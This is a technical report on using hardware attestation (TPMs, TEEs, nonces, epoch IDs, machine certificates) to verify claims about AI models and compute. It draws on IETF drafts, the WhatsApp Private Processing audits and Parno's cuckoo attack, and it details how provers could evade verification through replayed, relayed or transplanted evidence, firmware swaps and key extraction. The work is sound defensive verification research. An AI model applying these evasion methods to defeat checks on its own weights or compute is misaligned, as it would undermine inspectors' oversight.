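# Preventing transplanted attestations in the verification of AI models and compute

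## What an attestation proves and how it can be misapplied

Attestation is the process by which a computer's hardware signs statements about the computer's state so that a distant party can check them. These signed statements are called evidence. Network operators and cloud customers already use attestation to check which software a remote machine is running. AI governance researchers hope to use it to check developers' claims about their models and chips.

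Suppose a rule lets a company offer a powerful model to the public only after independent evaluators have tested it. The company submits model A. The evaluators test it on a machine with attestation hardware, which signs a certificate containing the results and a digital fingerprint of model A's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company then loads model B onto its public servers. When an inspector asks for proof of evaluation, the company sends the certificate for model A. The signature is valid and the certificate's contents are true, but the inspector can only query the public servers, not look inside them, so they cannot tell that the fingerprint belongs to a different model.

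This is a transplanted attestation, which is genuine evidence presented for a machine, network connection, model or whole training run that it does not describe. The cryptography in the example is intact, but the inspector lacks a binding, meaning a cryptographic or physical tie that makes a piece of evidence valid for one thing only.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use a rule of this kind as their first illustration in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND. They argue that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because the verifier must identify which models, data and code a developer used before running the tests that the rule calls for. Security features built into AI chips are one of six approaches they describe. The others are network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs,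 interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They say on-chip features give the greatest transparency into what chips are doing, but warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust.

### The parties to an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gave the field its common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, as when a bank's server decides whether to transact with the attester. An inspector of AI systems would often be both verifier and relying party.

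To appraise evidence, the verifier needs assurance that the attester's hardware is genuine. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, provides this through an endorsement, typically a certificate in which it signs a public key whose private counterpart exists only inside the device. The verifier also checks whether the software is acceptable by comparing the evidence with reference values, the known-good values that a manufacturer or software supplier publishes.

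RFC 9334 has no role for the company that owns the attester. AI verification needs one because the owner is the party with a reason to mislead. The company or state under examination is usually called the prover. In the opening case, the prover is the AI company, the attester is the machine that ran the evaluation, and the endorser is the chip maker.

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two environments within the attester. One collects and signs claims about the other, which they call the target environment. They require a secure association between the evidence and the target environment, because otherwise someone could trick the verifier into accepting claims from a different environment that may be more trustworthy than the real target. Their standard leaves the solution to this transplant problem to the designers of particular protocols.

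An endorsement, such as a manufacturer's certificate, shows that a device belongs to a family of good devices, but not which device it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that admits laptops to its network. The enterprise wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer, so it needs information specific to each device, such as the device's public key. Similarly, an inspector who accepts any genuine chip from a given manufacturer can't tell whether it is the chip they meant to inspect.

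The route that evidence takes also matters. In RFC 9334's background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the attester gets the result from the verifier first and can then show it to many relying parties. The company with its evaluation certificate is using the passport model. A border guard can compare the photograph in a real passport with the person holding it. The certificate for model A contains a fingerprint instead of a photograph, but the inspector can't see the model itself to check whether it matches.

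### Hashes, signatures and the TPM

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools, the first of which is the hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Researchers have found such pairs for the older SHA-1, the only hash function in the previous generation of TPMs. When hardware records a hash of code, configuration or data, that hash is called a measurement.

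A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and that nobody has altered it since. A certificate is a signed statement that connects a public key to its owner.

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. It keeps them in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM appends the new measurement to the old content, hashes the two together and stores the outcome:

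```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)
```

Here H is the hash function, and the double bar means that one string follows the other. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, a set of teaching slides, apply the rule to three successive pieces of code. Suppose that these are the firmware, the boot loader and the kernel (the core of the operating system), and that the register starts at zero. A small piece of fixed code runs first. It hashes the firmware, sends the hash m1 to the TPM, and only then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same with the boot loader, whose hash is m2, and the boot loader does the same with the kernel, whose hash is m3. The register passes through these values:

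```
P0 = 0
P1 = H(P0 || m1)    firmware
P2 = H(P1 || m2)    boot loader
P3 = H(P2 || m3)    kernel
```

The final value P3 depends on all three measurements and their order. Suppose an attacker replaces the boot loader with a malicious one whose hash is x. The firmware measures the replacement before starting it, so the register holds H(P1 || x) instead of P2. Once running, the malicious boot loader controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement. But to hide the measurement recorded before it ran, it would need a value y that brings the register back to P3, and finding one would mean defeating the hash function.

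This method depends on the fixed code that runs first, because nothing measures that code before it runs. It also depends on the component that sends measurements to the TPM, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a TPM does not collect them itself.

Next comes the exchange with the verifier. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set it out for routers, switches and firewalls. The verifier generates a nonce, a random value that it will use only once, and sends it with a request for certain registers. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce together with its attestation key, a private key that never leaves the chip. The result is a quote:

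```
quote = Sign(attestation key, nonce || PCR values)
```

The attester returns the quote along with a log of the individual measurements. The log does not need its own signature because the verifier can detect a doctored log by running the listed measurements through the extension rule and checking whether the result matches the signed register. The verifier then compares the log entries with the reference values. Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting a device if any of these checks fails, if the nonce in the quote differs from the one the verifier sent, or if too much time has passed between the request and the reply.

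A valid signature by itself shows only that some private key made it. To link the attestation key to a particular device, the manufacturer issues a certificate for the key. In the scheme for network equipment, the certificate contains the device's serial number and the public half of the attestation key, and a chain of intermediate certificates connects it to the manufacturer's root key. The verifier needs only the root key in advance, and it identifies the device by checking each signature down the chain. The attestation key in this scheme can sign only quotes, so malicious software cannot write a fake quote and have the TPM sign it as an ordinary message.

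The verifier has now learned that a TPM the manufacturer associates with a certain serial number signed these register values after the verifier issued its nonce, and that the values match a boot with known software. Asokan and Paverd list as a drawback that a TPM attestation covers only the initial loading of software. A server may boot correctly and load any AI model an hour later, and the registers will not show which one unless trusted software on the server also measures the model.

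### Reports from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine's software. Cloud companies mostly offer TEEs as confidential VMs, which are virtual machines that run inside a TEE and whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host can't read it. Customers want to know that the confidential VM they rent is real, so TEEs come with their own kind of attestation.

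A TPM's registers record how a whole machine started, while a TEE report describes one protected workload. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains how the workload is measured. The untrusted host copies the customer's software image into memory and hands it over to the TEE. The TEE hashes what it receives and keeps this hash, called the launch measurement, for later reports. Each report also lists the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier that the manufacturer assigned to the chip. The hardware signs the whole report with a key certified by the processor vendor.

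According to ANSSI, the host can add pages of memory after startup, and the launch measurement in the report will not reflect their content. The usual remedy, which resembles the measured boot of a TPM, is to have the first pages contain only code that verifies the next piece of code before starting it. In commercial clouds, the customer often cannot check this whole chain of verification, because the provider injects its own firmware into the confidential VM and does not always release it for review.

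The report also contains a free field, which provides most of the protection against transplants. Software inside the TEE can put a value of its choice in this field before the hardware signs the report. The slides by Asokan and Paverd show this for SGX, an Intel technology that isolates single programs in protected areas called enclaves. An enclave passes a message to the processor, which returns a report that holds the enclave's identity and the message under a single authentication code. The field is small, so software normally fills it with a hash of larger data.

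Consider a confidential VM that wants to prove that a certain encryption key belongs to it:

1. The software inside the VM generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. It places the hash of the public key in the free field and requests a report.
3. The hardware signs the launch measurement and the free field together.
4. The verifier receives the report and the public key, hashes the key, and compares the hash with the field.

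If everything matches, the verifier knows that software with this launch measurement named this key. The hardware signs whatever value the software puts in the field, without checking it. The verifier therefore has to establish separately, for instance by reading the source code behind the reference value, that the software names only keys that it generated itself and never shares.

Asokan and Paverd describe the same construction in MirrorLink, a standard for using smartphone services on a car's display. The car permits only some kinds of content while someone is driving, so it must check what sort of application is sending the pictures. It sends the phone a nonce n, and the phone selects a property p to attest. An attestation service in the phone's TEE checks the application's identity, verifies that p holds for it, and signs n, p and the hash of the application's public key as a single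 message. The car checks the signature and the property, and saves the public key. The application signs its later data with the matching private key. Without the hash, the car could verify that some approved application existed on the phone, but not that this application was sending the pictures.

Most proposed bindings for AI systems are variations on this construction. The value in the field can stand for the key of an encrypted connection, the weights of a model or the evidence from another chip. If the field is empty, the report still identifies the software that the TEE started with, but does not tie the TEE to the connection, model or other chips that the verifier is asking about.

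### Replay, relay, diversion and forgery

Sardar (2026) points out in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that attestation has to work against an adversary at the endpoint, who may have full administrative control of the machine or even physical possession of it. Ordinary guidance on network security assumes instead that the machines at both ends of a connection are sound and that the attacker is between them. The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF as a proposed update to RFC 9334. The IETF has not endorsed it, and parts of it are openly polemical, but its definitions of three attacks are useful.

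In a replay, the adversary presents old evidence from an attester after the attester's state has changed. A company might boot a server with approved software on Monday, save the evidence, install different software on Tuesday, and keep sending Monday's evidence.

In a relay, the adversary receives a live request for attestation, passes it to a different, genuine attester, and presents the answer as its own. A company with one compliant server and ninety-nine noncompliant ones could use the compliant server to answer for all of them. A nonce stops replay but not relay, because the compliant server signs the fresh nonce as it should. Sardar likewise defines replay as involving the same attester at different times, and relay as involving different attesters. The definition of relay also gives the adversary access to "suitable binding material", meaning whatever the protocol relied on to tie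 the evidence to its presenter. In the cuckoo attack, the best-known variant for TPMs, malware forwards the verifier's request to a TPM in a machine that the attacker controls.

In a diversion, an adversary who controls the network redirects a client from the machine it meant to reach, at one particular provider, to another machine that can also show valid evidence. The client checks the evidence, finds nothing wrong, and sends its confidential data to the wrong machine. Sardar refers to a formal analysis that found such attacks possible where the evidence contains no unique hardware identifier. Designers of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that secures most web traffic, have to deal with both relay and diversion.

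Someone who extracts an attestation key from a chip can forge evidence instead of transplanting it. Transplanted evidence describes the state of a real machine, but a forger can sign any register values, any nonce and any content of the free field, whether or not a machine in that state ever existed. The bindings inside forged evidence are therefore worthless, because the forger can fill in whatever the verifier expects. Birkholz and colleagues treat the protection of attestation keys as a precondition for everything else, and Fedorkow and colleagues list compromised keys as a separate threat from replay and person-in-the-middle attacks.

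Sardar's definition of diversion blurs this distinction because it assumes an adversary who already has access to the attestation key of "any machine in the world", so every diversion in this sense begins with a compromised key. The two can still be distinguished by asking what would have stopped the attacker. An attacker who extracts the key of a single server in a private workshop can produce flawless evidence, but only in that server's name. A client that accepts any genuine machine will accept this evidence, while one with a list of the provider's own machines will reject it because the workshop server is not on the list. Without a binding to a particular machine, one compromised chip endangers every client, and that part of the attack belongs with transplants. Birkholz and colleagues mention the corresponding defence of storing the keys of specific devices with the verifier instead of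 relying on the manufacturer's key for every device it has made.

Checking a machine's identity does not help if the stolen key belongs to a machine on the list. The remedies are using better-protected hardware, revoking the compromised key's certificate and, where a software patch can close the hole, requiring current firmware. Key theft should worry anyone who hopes to use attestation between rival states. ANSSI reports that hardware attacks have extracted secret keys from TEEs, and that vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A cloud customer can sometimes accept that exclusion, but an inspector of AI data centers cannot easily do so, because the prover owns the building, employs the technicians and can spend as long as it likes attacking a chip. Someone in the manufacturer's supply chain, or a government with power over the manufacturer, might also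 obtain copies of the keys before the chip reaches a customer.

Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a TPM from an authentic device to a counterfeit one, the verifier may be unable to tell the two apart. The thief has not extracted any key, and the chip still signs as designed, but it is now on a different board. Cryptography offers little protection against this, and Fedorkow and colleagues recommend that owners physically protect their devices.

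### The links that have to hold

The only failure in the opening case was that the evidence described the wrong model. That could happen even with evidence that was a minute old, came from the machine the inspector had in mind, and arrived over a well-protected connection. Any one of these links between the evidence and what it is meant to describe can fail while the others hold, so a verifier has to consider each separately.

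Which ties matter depends on the claim. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four subgoals. For computing that a developer has declared, the verifier checks that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score in an evaluation. For undeclared computing, the verifier checks that all use of the known data centers is accounted for, and that nobody is running hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Attestation can contribute to the first three subgoals, though the third would require something close to a workload certificate, a proposed signed record of which code, data and model a chip processed. Attestation helps little with hidden data centers, because an undisclosed chip sends no evidence to anyone. To find them, the verifier depends on sources such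 as intelligence work and whistleblowers.

| Link | Question the verifier must be able to answer | What a prover could present if the link is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moment | Does this evidence describe the attester's state now, or an earlier one? | Evidence from before a change of software |
| Machine | Which physical machine signed, and is it the one under examination? | Evidence from another genuine machine |
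| Place | Where is that machine? | Evidence from a machine in a different building or country |
| Connection | Does the encrypted connection end inside the environment that the evidence describes? | Evidence from an environment that is not at the other end of the line |
| Companion chips | Do the processors that do the AI work belong to the system that the evidence describes? | Evidence from chips that take no part in the work |
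| Weights and outputs | Did the model with these weights produce these answers? | The certificate of an evaluated model, in place of one for the model in use |
| Training run | Did the run in this record produce this model? | An accurate record of some other run |
| Total computing | Does the evidence cover everything the chips did? | Accurate evidence about part of the work, as if it were all of it |

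## Showing that evidence is current

A signature on evidence does not expire by itself, so to rule out replays a verifier needs another way to tell how old the evidence is. Birkholz and colleagues consider evidence fresh when its claims still reflect the latest state of the attester. They point out that no method guarantees this, because the software may change a moment after the hardware signs. The verifier can only set an age limit, such as ten minutes, and reject older evidence.

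### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 gives three ways to enforce such a limit. In the first, the attester writes the time into the evidence before signing it, and the verifier compares this timestamp with its own clock. The verifier does not have to send anything beforehand, and any number of verifiers can check the same evidence. However, the clocks have to be synchronized, and the verifier needs a reason to trust the attester's clock, usually an endorsement. Many TEEs have no clock and would have to take the time from the host machine. A prover that owns the host can then put any date on its evidence.

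A verifier that uses a nonce needs only its own clock to check that evidence is current. Evidence that contains the nonce must have been created after the nonce, so the verifier records when it sent the nonce and how long the reply took. Each check requires an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the reply arrives. A second verifier can't infer anything about timing from a nonce that someone else chose, so it has to send its own nonce and get its own signature.

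The third method uses epoch identifiers, or epoch IDs. A distributor broadcasts a new ID to attesters and verifiers at regular intervals. The attester includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier checks that the ID is recent. The verifier should accept the last few IDs it received, not just the newest, because a broadcast does not reach everyone at once. It has to accept more IDs when the network is slower or the epochs are shorter. Many machines can use the same ID, and can use it more than once. Only the distributor needs a clock. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) have drafted an IETF specification for such identifiers, called *Epoch Markers*.

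Suppose a server boots approved software at 9:00 and signs evidence at 12:00. At 12:05 the company reboots it with different software, but keeps the 12:00 evidence to show a verifier whose limit is ten minutes. In the nonce version, the verifier sent its nonce at 11:59. In the epoch version, the distributor broadcasts a new epoch ID every five minutes (at 11:58, 12:03, 12:08 and so on), and the verifier accepts the two latest IDs.

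| Method | What the evidence contains | If the company presents it at 12:07 | If the company presents it at 12:12 | Oldest evidence the verifier could accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The time 12:00 | Accepted, 7 minutes old | Rejected, 12 minutes old | 10 minutes, plus any clock error |
| Nonce | The value sent at 11:59 | Accepted, 8 minutes after the nonce | Rejected, 13 minutes after the nonce | 10 minutes |
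| Epoch ID | The ID broadcast at 11:58 | Accepted, second-latest ID | Rejected, ID no longer among the latest two | Two epochs, or 10 minutes, plus any delay in the broadcast |

At 12:07 all three methods accept evidence that stopped being true two minutes earlier. They differ in how far the verifier can tighten the limit. With timestamps, the verifier has to allow for clock error. If the attester's clock runs a minute fast, a ten-minute limit lets through evidence that is eleven minutes old. With epoch IDs, the verifier has to allow for the slowest delivery of a broadcast. With a nonce, it only has to allow for the time an honest machine needs to answer. If the verifier sends a new nonce at 12:07 and waits just a few seconds for an answer, it will reject the saved evidence because the new nonce isn't in it.

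Nonces require a lot of work when there are many machines and verifiers. An inspector who wants to check 100,000 chips every minute must manage 100,000 exchanges a minute, and a second inspector doubles the number of signatures the chips must produce. With epoch IDs, each chip can sign once per epoch for all inspectors, and the record an inspector keeps does not grow with the number of chips.

But everyone then depends on the distributor and on the network that carries its broadcasts. An attacker who can alter the IDs can keep all participants in one epoch forever, so old evidence never expires. Authenticating the broadcasts prevents this, and a transport that detects gaps and reordering deals with dropped or reordered IDs. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that even with such a transport, an attacker can delay the IDs and so get a verifier to accept evidence from a past epoch.

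A verifier can also combine nonces with timestamps. If the attester's clock is tamper-proof but wrong, one exchange with a nonce can establish how far off it is, and the verifier can rely on timestamps after that. In the passport model, where the attester carries a verifier's result to other parties, both the evidence and the result need a time limit. The verifier can write an expiry time into the result, or the relying party can apply its own limit.

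### Why the attester must not choose the nonce

A nonce doesn't show that evidence is current if the party under examination can choose or predict it. If a company's server generates its own nonces, the company could run approved software on Monday and have the hardware sign evidence for a thousand random values. It could then change the software and answer each later request with a piece of the stored evidence. Each nonce would be new to the verifier, even though all the evidence dated from Monday.

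RFC 9711, the IETF standard for a widely used format for attestation claims, describes the nonce as a value "usually derived remotely". In a July 2026 draft, Sardar argues that the nonce should always come from outside the attester, because an attester that generates its own can prepare evidence in advance and later present a past state as current.

The nonce may come from either the verifier or the relying party. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a working-group draft on attestation in certificate requests, allows both. The relying party can generate the nonce and pass it to the verifier, or the verifier's result can repeat the nonce from the evidence so that the relying party can compare it. If inspectors from two rival states examine the same data center, each would want to contribute a nonce, because otherwise one would have to trust that the other did not give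 the nonce to the prover in advance.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta left the nonce out of Private Processing, a system whose privacy depended on attestation. Meta (2025) announced it as an optional WhatsApp feature that lets AI work on users' messages without anyone, including Meta, being able to read them. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so a server would normally need the plain text to summarize them, which would expose it to Meta. Meta instead processes the messages inside confidential VMs, and the user's phone checks the attestation before it sends anything. As in the verification of AI rules, the check has to work even if the company that owns the machines tries to defeat it.

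Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) describes the review, which six consultants carried out in February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code, then five engineer-days in April and May checking the fixes. The team had the source code and access to running machines, and assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access to the servers. They did not try any physical attacks, or review the firmware from AMD and Nvidia or the software of outside partners.

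They found 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Three of the high-severity issues arose because the phone did not check the evidence for its age, the firmware's patch level or the machine's identity. In two others, the confidential VMs loaded data without measuring it. Two more made it hard for outsiders to audit the approved software, and in the last, the servers did not verify the evidence from their GPUs.

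When a phone connected, the server presented a self-signed certificate with an attestation report embedded in it. The report's free field held the hash of the certificate's public key, which tied the key to an approved software image. But the report contained nothing from the phone, so a server could reuse the same certificate and report for any number of connections. The phone could not tell how recently the hardware had signed the report.

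Suppose an attacker extracted the certificate's private key from a confidential VM just once. The attacker still could not sign new reports, because the attestation key would remain in the processor. If every report had to contain a new nonce, the stolen key would be of little use without continued access to the processor. Without the nonce, the attacker could keep presenting the old report with the stolen key from an ordinary computer with no TEE, and read whatever phones sent to it. The report would be genuine, but it would describe a different machine from the one the phones were connected to.

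Hess and colleagues explain that an attacker who has to succeed only once can do so in a workshop instead of a live data center. This matters because physical attacks on this type of processor are often noisy or unreliable, and some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, may need millions of signatures. The attacked machine did not have to belong to Meta. Meta has since narrowed this gap by publishing the identities of its hosts.

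Meta fixed the missing nonce by using the client random value, a random number that the client already sends at the start of every TLS handshake. The server now includes this number in the attestation report, and the phone rejects any report whose number does not match the one it sent. The fix needs no extra round trip, but the processor has to sign a new report for each connection. Like any nonce, the client random value prevents an attacker from replaying an old report but not from relaying a new one.

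The finding on patch levels was that outdated firmware could also pass for current. AMD's processors have a different signing key for each level of security patches, and firmware can derive the keys for its own level and lower ones, but not for higher ones. The patch level appears both in the attestation report, where the firmware fills it in, and in AMD's certificate for the key. The phone relied on the report, so an attacker who had compromised outdated firmware could enter the latest patch level. As with a nonce that the attester generates, the component being checked supplied the evidence that it was current. The phone now compares the patch level in the report with the one in the certificate, which the firmware cannot alter.

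Reference values can go stale too. In a separate audit of the same service for the security company NCC Group, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report that the system set no age limit on the signed proof that a software image was on the public list of approved images. An attacker could have kept using an old image with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. The attestation report would have been recent and accurate, but the approval would have been out of date. Meta fixed this as well, and Hess and colleagues report that the proofs for VM images now expire after three weeks.

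Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a later account of the audit, reports that Meta resolved 16 issues before launch and partly resolved another four. Meta chose to leave the remaining eight open, all low-severity or informational. It resolved six of the eight high-severity issues. The two it partly resolved were the check on machine identity and outsiders' inability to rebuild the software images from source code.

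### The gap between measurement and use

Even a fresh report would not have revealed the two problems with unmeasured data. The confidential VMs read a configuration file after the hardware had taken the launch measurement, and they accepted tables from the host that describe the available hardware to the operating system. Someone in control of the host could have used either the file or the tables to change what the approved software did, and the report would still have passed verification. Meta now allows only a fixed set of configuration variables and restricts their values. It also includes the expected hash of the tables in the launch measurement, and the VM checks the tables against that hash during startup.

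Even if a machine measures everything it loads, the code can change after it is loaded. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008) point out in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* that a TPM register reflects the code as it was when measured, not as it is when the TPM signs. Security researchers call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. To demonstrate it, Bratus and colleagues wrote a small login program, let the system load and measure it, and then altered the running copy in memory so that it accepted wrong passwords. The registers did not change. The researchers then restored the original code, so a later measurement would have found nothing wrong either. The attack assumed a flaw in the operating system's kernel that gave them some control over memory, but such flaws are common enough that a verifier can't rule them out.

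A nonce does not help here, because the TPM signs the new nonce together with the old register values. In the earlier timeline, a verifier that sends a nonce at 11:59 and appraises the reply at 12:01 knows that the signature is at most two minutes old. The measurements, however, date from the boot at 9:00. Birkholz and colleagues give a formula for this case, provided that the verifier trusts the attester to state how much time passed between measuring and signing:

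```
age of measurement <= (time appraised - time nonce sent)
                      + (time signed - time measured)
                   =  2 minutes + 3 hours
```

If the verifier applies its ten-minute limit to this sum, the server has to measure its software again rather than just re-sign the old values.

Bratus and colleagues wanted the TPM to reflect any change to measured memory as it happens. They considered two designs. The first measures the program again after every change and extends a TPM register with the result. The second responds only to the first change, by extending the register with a random value. Since software can extend the register but not set it to a chosen value, an attacker has no practical way to return it to the approved value, even by restoring the original code. The researchers built the second design because it takes less computing time, using a hypervisor (the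 software layer that runs virtual machines) in place of the modified memory hardware they would have preferred. It detected all three attacks they tried, with almost no loss of speed.

The design protects only code and data that should never change. It does not detect an attacker who makes an unaltered program misbehave by feeding it malicious input. The prototype also missed changes by devices that write to memory without going through the processor's memory management.

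Other systems measure repeatedly. Bratus and colleagues describe Copilot, which uses a separate card in the computer to rehash the operating system's kernel at regular intervals and compare the hashes with known-good values. An attacker who restores the kernel before each check could escape detection. BIND leaves less time for tampering by measuring a critical piece of code immediately before running it. It also isolates the code while it runs and ties the measurement to the data that the code produces, but programmers have to mark the critical pieces by hand.

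### Showing that firmware stayed in place

An inspector of AI chips would need assurance about months of operation. Baker and colleagues note that on-chip verification requires certain firmware to be present continuously, not only during checks. If a company can replace the firmware after one check and restore it before the next, every piece of evidence it sends will be true and fresh, but none of it will reveal the change.

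One option is to send queries at random times and require a fast answer. If the company runs forbidden firmware for a tenth of the time, a single query at a random moment has a 90 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 50 independent queries all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent. This assumes that the company can't restore the approved firmware between receiving a query and having to answer it, so the deadline has to be short. The chips also have to be reachable at any moment, which Baker and colleagues warn may be incompatible with an air gap, the physical separation of a sensitive computer from outside networks.

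Another option is a hardware counter that can only go up. It would advance with every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and would have to be large enough never to overflow back to zero. An inspector would read it at the start and end of a period, and any increase would reveal a firmware swap at any point in between, however brief. Unlike random queries, the counter would not need a permanent connection. But it would have to be built into the chips, and it would detect only firmware that lacks a proper signature. It would not advance if someone tampered with signed firmware in memory, as Bratus and colleagues did with their login program.

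Baker and colleagues also suggest updating the firmware so that nobody can turn off secure boot, the feature that makes a chip start only signed firmware. Hardware vendors have tried this before, and attackers found exploitable flaws. Related ideas rely on continuous power. The chip's system software could record the time since it last started, or hold in memory a password that the verifier supplied at startup and return it on request. Restarting the chip would erase the password. Electricity meters outside the chip could provide a separate check that it had kept running.

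The on-chip options share a weakness. Firmware usually takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might report the hash of the approved version. Baker and colleagues say that ruling this out may require inspectors to take apart a sample of chips and scan the memory that holds the first code to run.

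## Showing which machine produced the evidence

A nonce rules out old evidence but not a relay, in which another genuine machine answers in place of the one being inspected. To detect the substitution, the inspector has to know in advance which key belongs to the right machine.

### The cuckoo attack

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) pointed out that TPM users had no standard way to learn which public key belonged to the TPM in their computer. Earlier research had assumed that the user already had the right key. Parno describes a user, Alice, who wants to check her email on a computer that may contain malware. She has a phone or USB device that she trusts to verify attestations, and she is satisfied that nobody has tampered with the computer's hardware.

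Alice's device sends a nonce to the computer. Malware on the computer forwards it to a second machine, which the attacker owns and which runs approved software. That machine's TPM signs a valid quote, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the TPM is genuine. Alice concludes that the computer in front of her is safe and types her password, which the malware captures. Encrypting the password with the TPM's key would not help, because the key belongs to the attacker's TPM, and TPMs are not guaranteed to resist someone who physically holds them. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

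Parno wrote out Alice's reasoning in predicate logic to find the faulty step. In the rules below, p is a person, c is a computer and t is a TPM. On(t, c) means that t is in c. PhysSecure(c) means that c's hardware is safe from tampering, and SaysSecure(p, c) means that p vouches for this. CompSaysOn(c, t) means that c reports that it contains t. TrustedT and TrustedC mean that the user can trust the TPM and the computer, respectively.

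```
1. TrustedPerson(p) and SaysSecure(p, c)  ->  PhysSecure(c)
2. On(t, c) and not PhysSecure(c)         ->  not TrustedT(t)
3. On(t, c) and PhysSecure(c)             ->  TrustedT(t)
4. On(t, c) and TrustedT(t)               ->  TrustedC(c)
5. On(t, c) and not TrustedT(t)           ->  not TrustedC(c)
6. CompSaysOn(c, t)                       ->  On(t, c)
```

Let C be Alice's computer, M the attacker's machine and T the TPM inside M. Alice trusts herself and vouches for C, so C is physically secure by rule 1. The malware makes C report that it contains T, so T is on C by rule 6. Rules 3 and 4 then imply that Alice can trust both T and C. But the other rules contradict this conclusion, because T is really in M, which is not physically secure. Rule 2 therefore implies that she can't trust T, and rule 5 implies that she can't trust C either.

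The failure comes from rule 6, which allows a computer's own report to establish which TPM it contains. Parno argues that the other five rules must be kept because they describe the problem itself.

### Why no remedy was fully satisfying

Parno rejects the obvious remedy of disconnecting the computer from the network. The attacker physically possesses T and can extract its key, so the malware could imitate T without any connection. Disconnecting the computer also changes nothing in the logic, because none of the rules involves a network. Timing the replies would not work either, partly because TPMs of the period took half a second or more to sign.

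Alice could also try to make sure that the computer has no malware. The simplest approach is to assume it is clean, but unprotected PCs at the time became infected within minutes, and some new devices shipped with malware. A system called Pioneer runs calculations that malware can't imitate without a measurable delay, but it works only if the computer is offline and Alice knows details of its hardware. Removing malware so that she can communicate safely with the TPM is also circular, because she wanted the TPM in order to detect malware.

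That leaves replacing rule 6. Alice needs either a hardware channel that malware can't control or the word of a person she trusts:

```
6a. HwSaysOn(t, c)                              ->  On(t, c)
6b. TrustedPerson(p) and PersonSaysOn(p, t, c)  ->  On(t, c)
```

Parno examines four hardware channels and four ways to obtain the TPM's key from a trusted source.

| Remedy | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
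| A new port wired directly to the TPM | Leaves little room for user error | The whole industry would have to adopt a new connector |
| An existing port, such as USB | Needs no new hardware | Software on the computer controls the path to the TPM, so malware can change it |
| A signal from the processor when it starts a protected piece of code | Processors can already measure such code | Existing ports can't carry the signal in a form that malware can't fake |
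| A button that starts trusted code | Malware can't override it | It needs extra hardware, and a user who connects the device before pressing the button can still be fooled |
| A barcode on the case with a hash of the TPM's key | Taking a picture is easy | The user needs a trustworthy smartphone, and someone could replace the barcode |
| The same hash as printed text | Needs no camera | The user has to enter a long string correctly |
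| Startup firmware that displays the key | Needs no special device | The user has to restart the computer and can't tell whether its firmware is trustworthy |
| A third party's certificate linking the TPM to a machine | The verifier only checks a signature | The third party first has to solve the same problem |

Parno considers the dedicated port the most secure of these options, but thinks manufacturers are unlikely to build it. Of the options they might realistically adopt, Parno prefers the printed hash, but leaves a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

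An inspector of AI servers has some advantages over Alice, being able to bring equipment, take time over each machine and ask the owner to restart it. But Alice could vouch for the hardware, and an inspector can't do that for servers in a building that the prover owns and staffs. Without PhysSecure(c), rule 3 no longer applies, so the inspector may know exactly which TPM is in a server and still have no grounds to trust it. Besides knowing which machine signed, the inspector needs a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with it.

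### Certificates for chips and machines

A TPM's manufacturer issues an endorsement certificate, which shows that a public key belongs to a genuine TPM. To protect the owner's privacy, most TPMs sign quotes with a different key. The owner uses the endorsement certificate to obtain an anonymous certificate for this signing key, so the verifier learns that the key is in some genuine TPM but not which one. Version 1.2 of the TPM standard also supports direct anonymous attestation, in which a TPM proves that it is genuine without revealing its identity to the verifier. Parno notes that both methods allow the cuckoo attack. The network equipment certificates that Fedorkow and colleagues describe include the device's serial number, so they are not anonymous.

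In a platform certificate, the computer's manufacturer signs a statement that a particular TPM is in a particular machine. This amounts to the third-party certificate in Parno's list. The manufacturer knows which TPM it installed, but not what happened to the machine after it left the factory.

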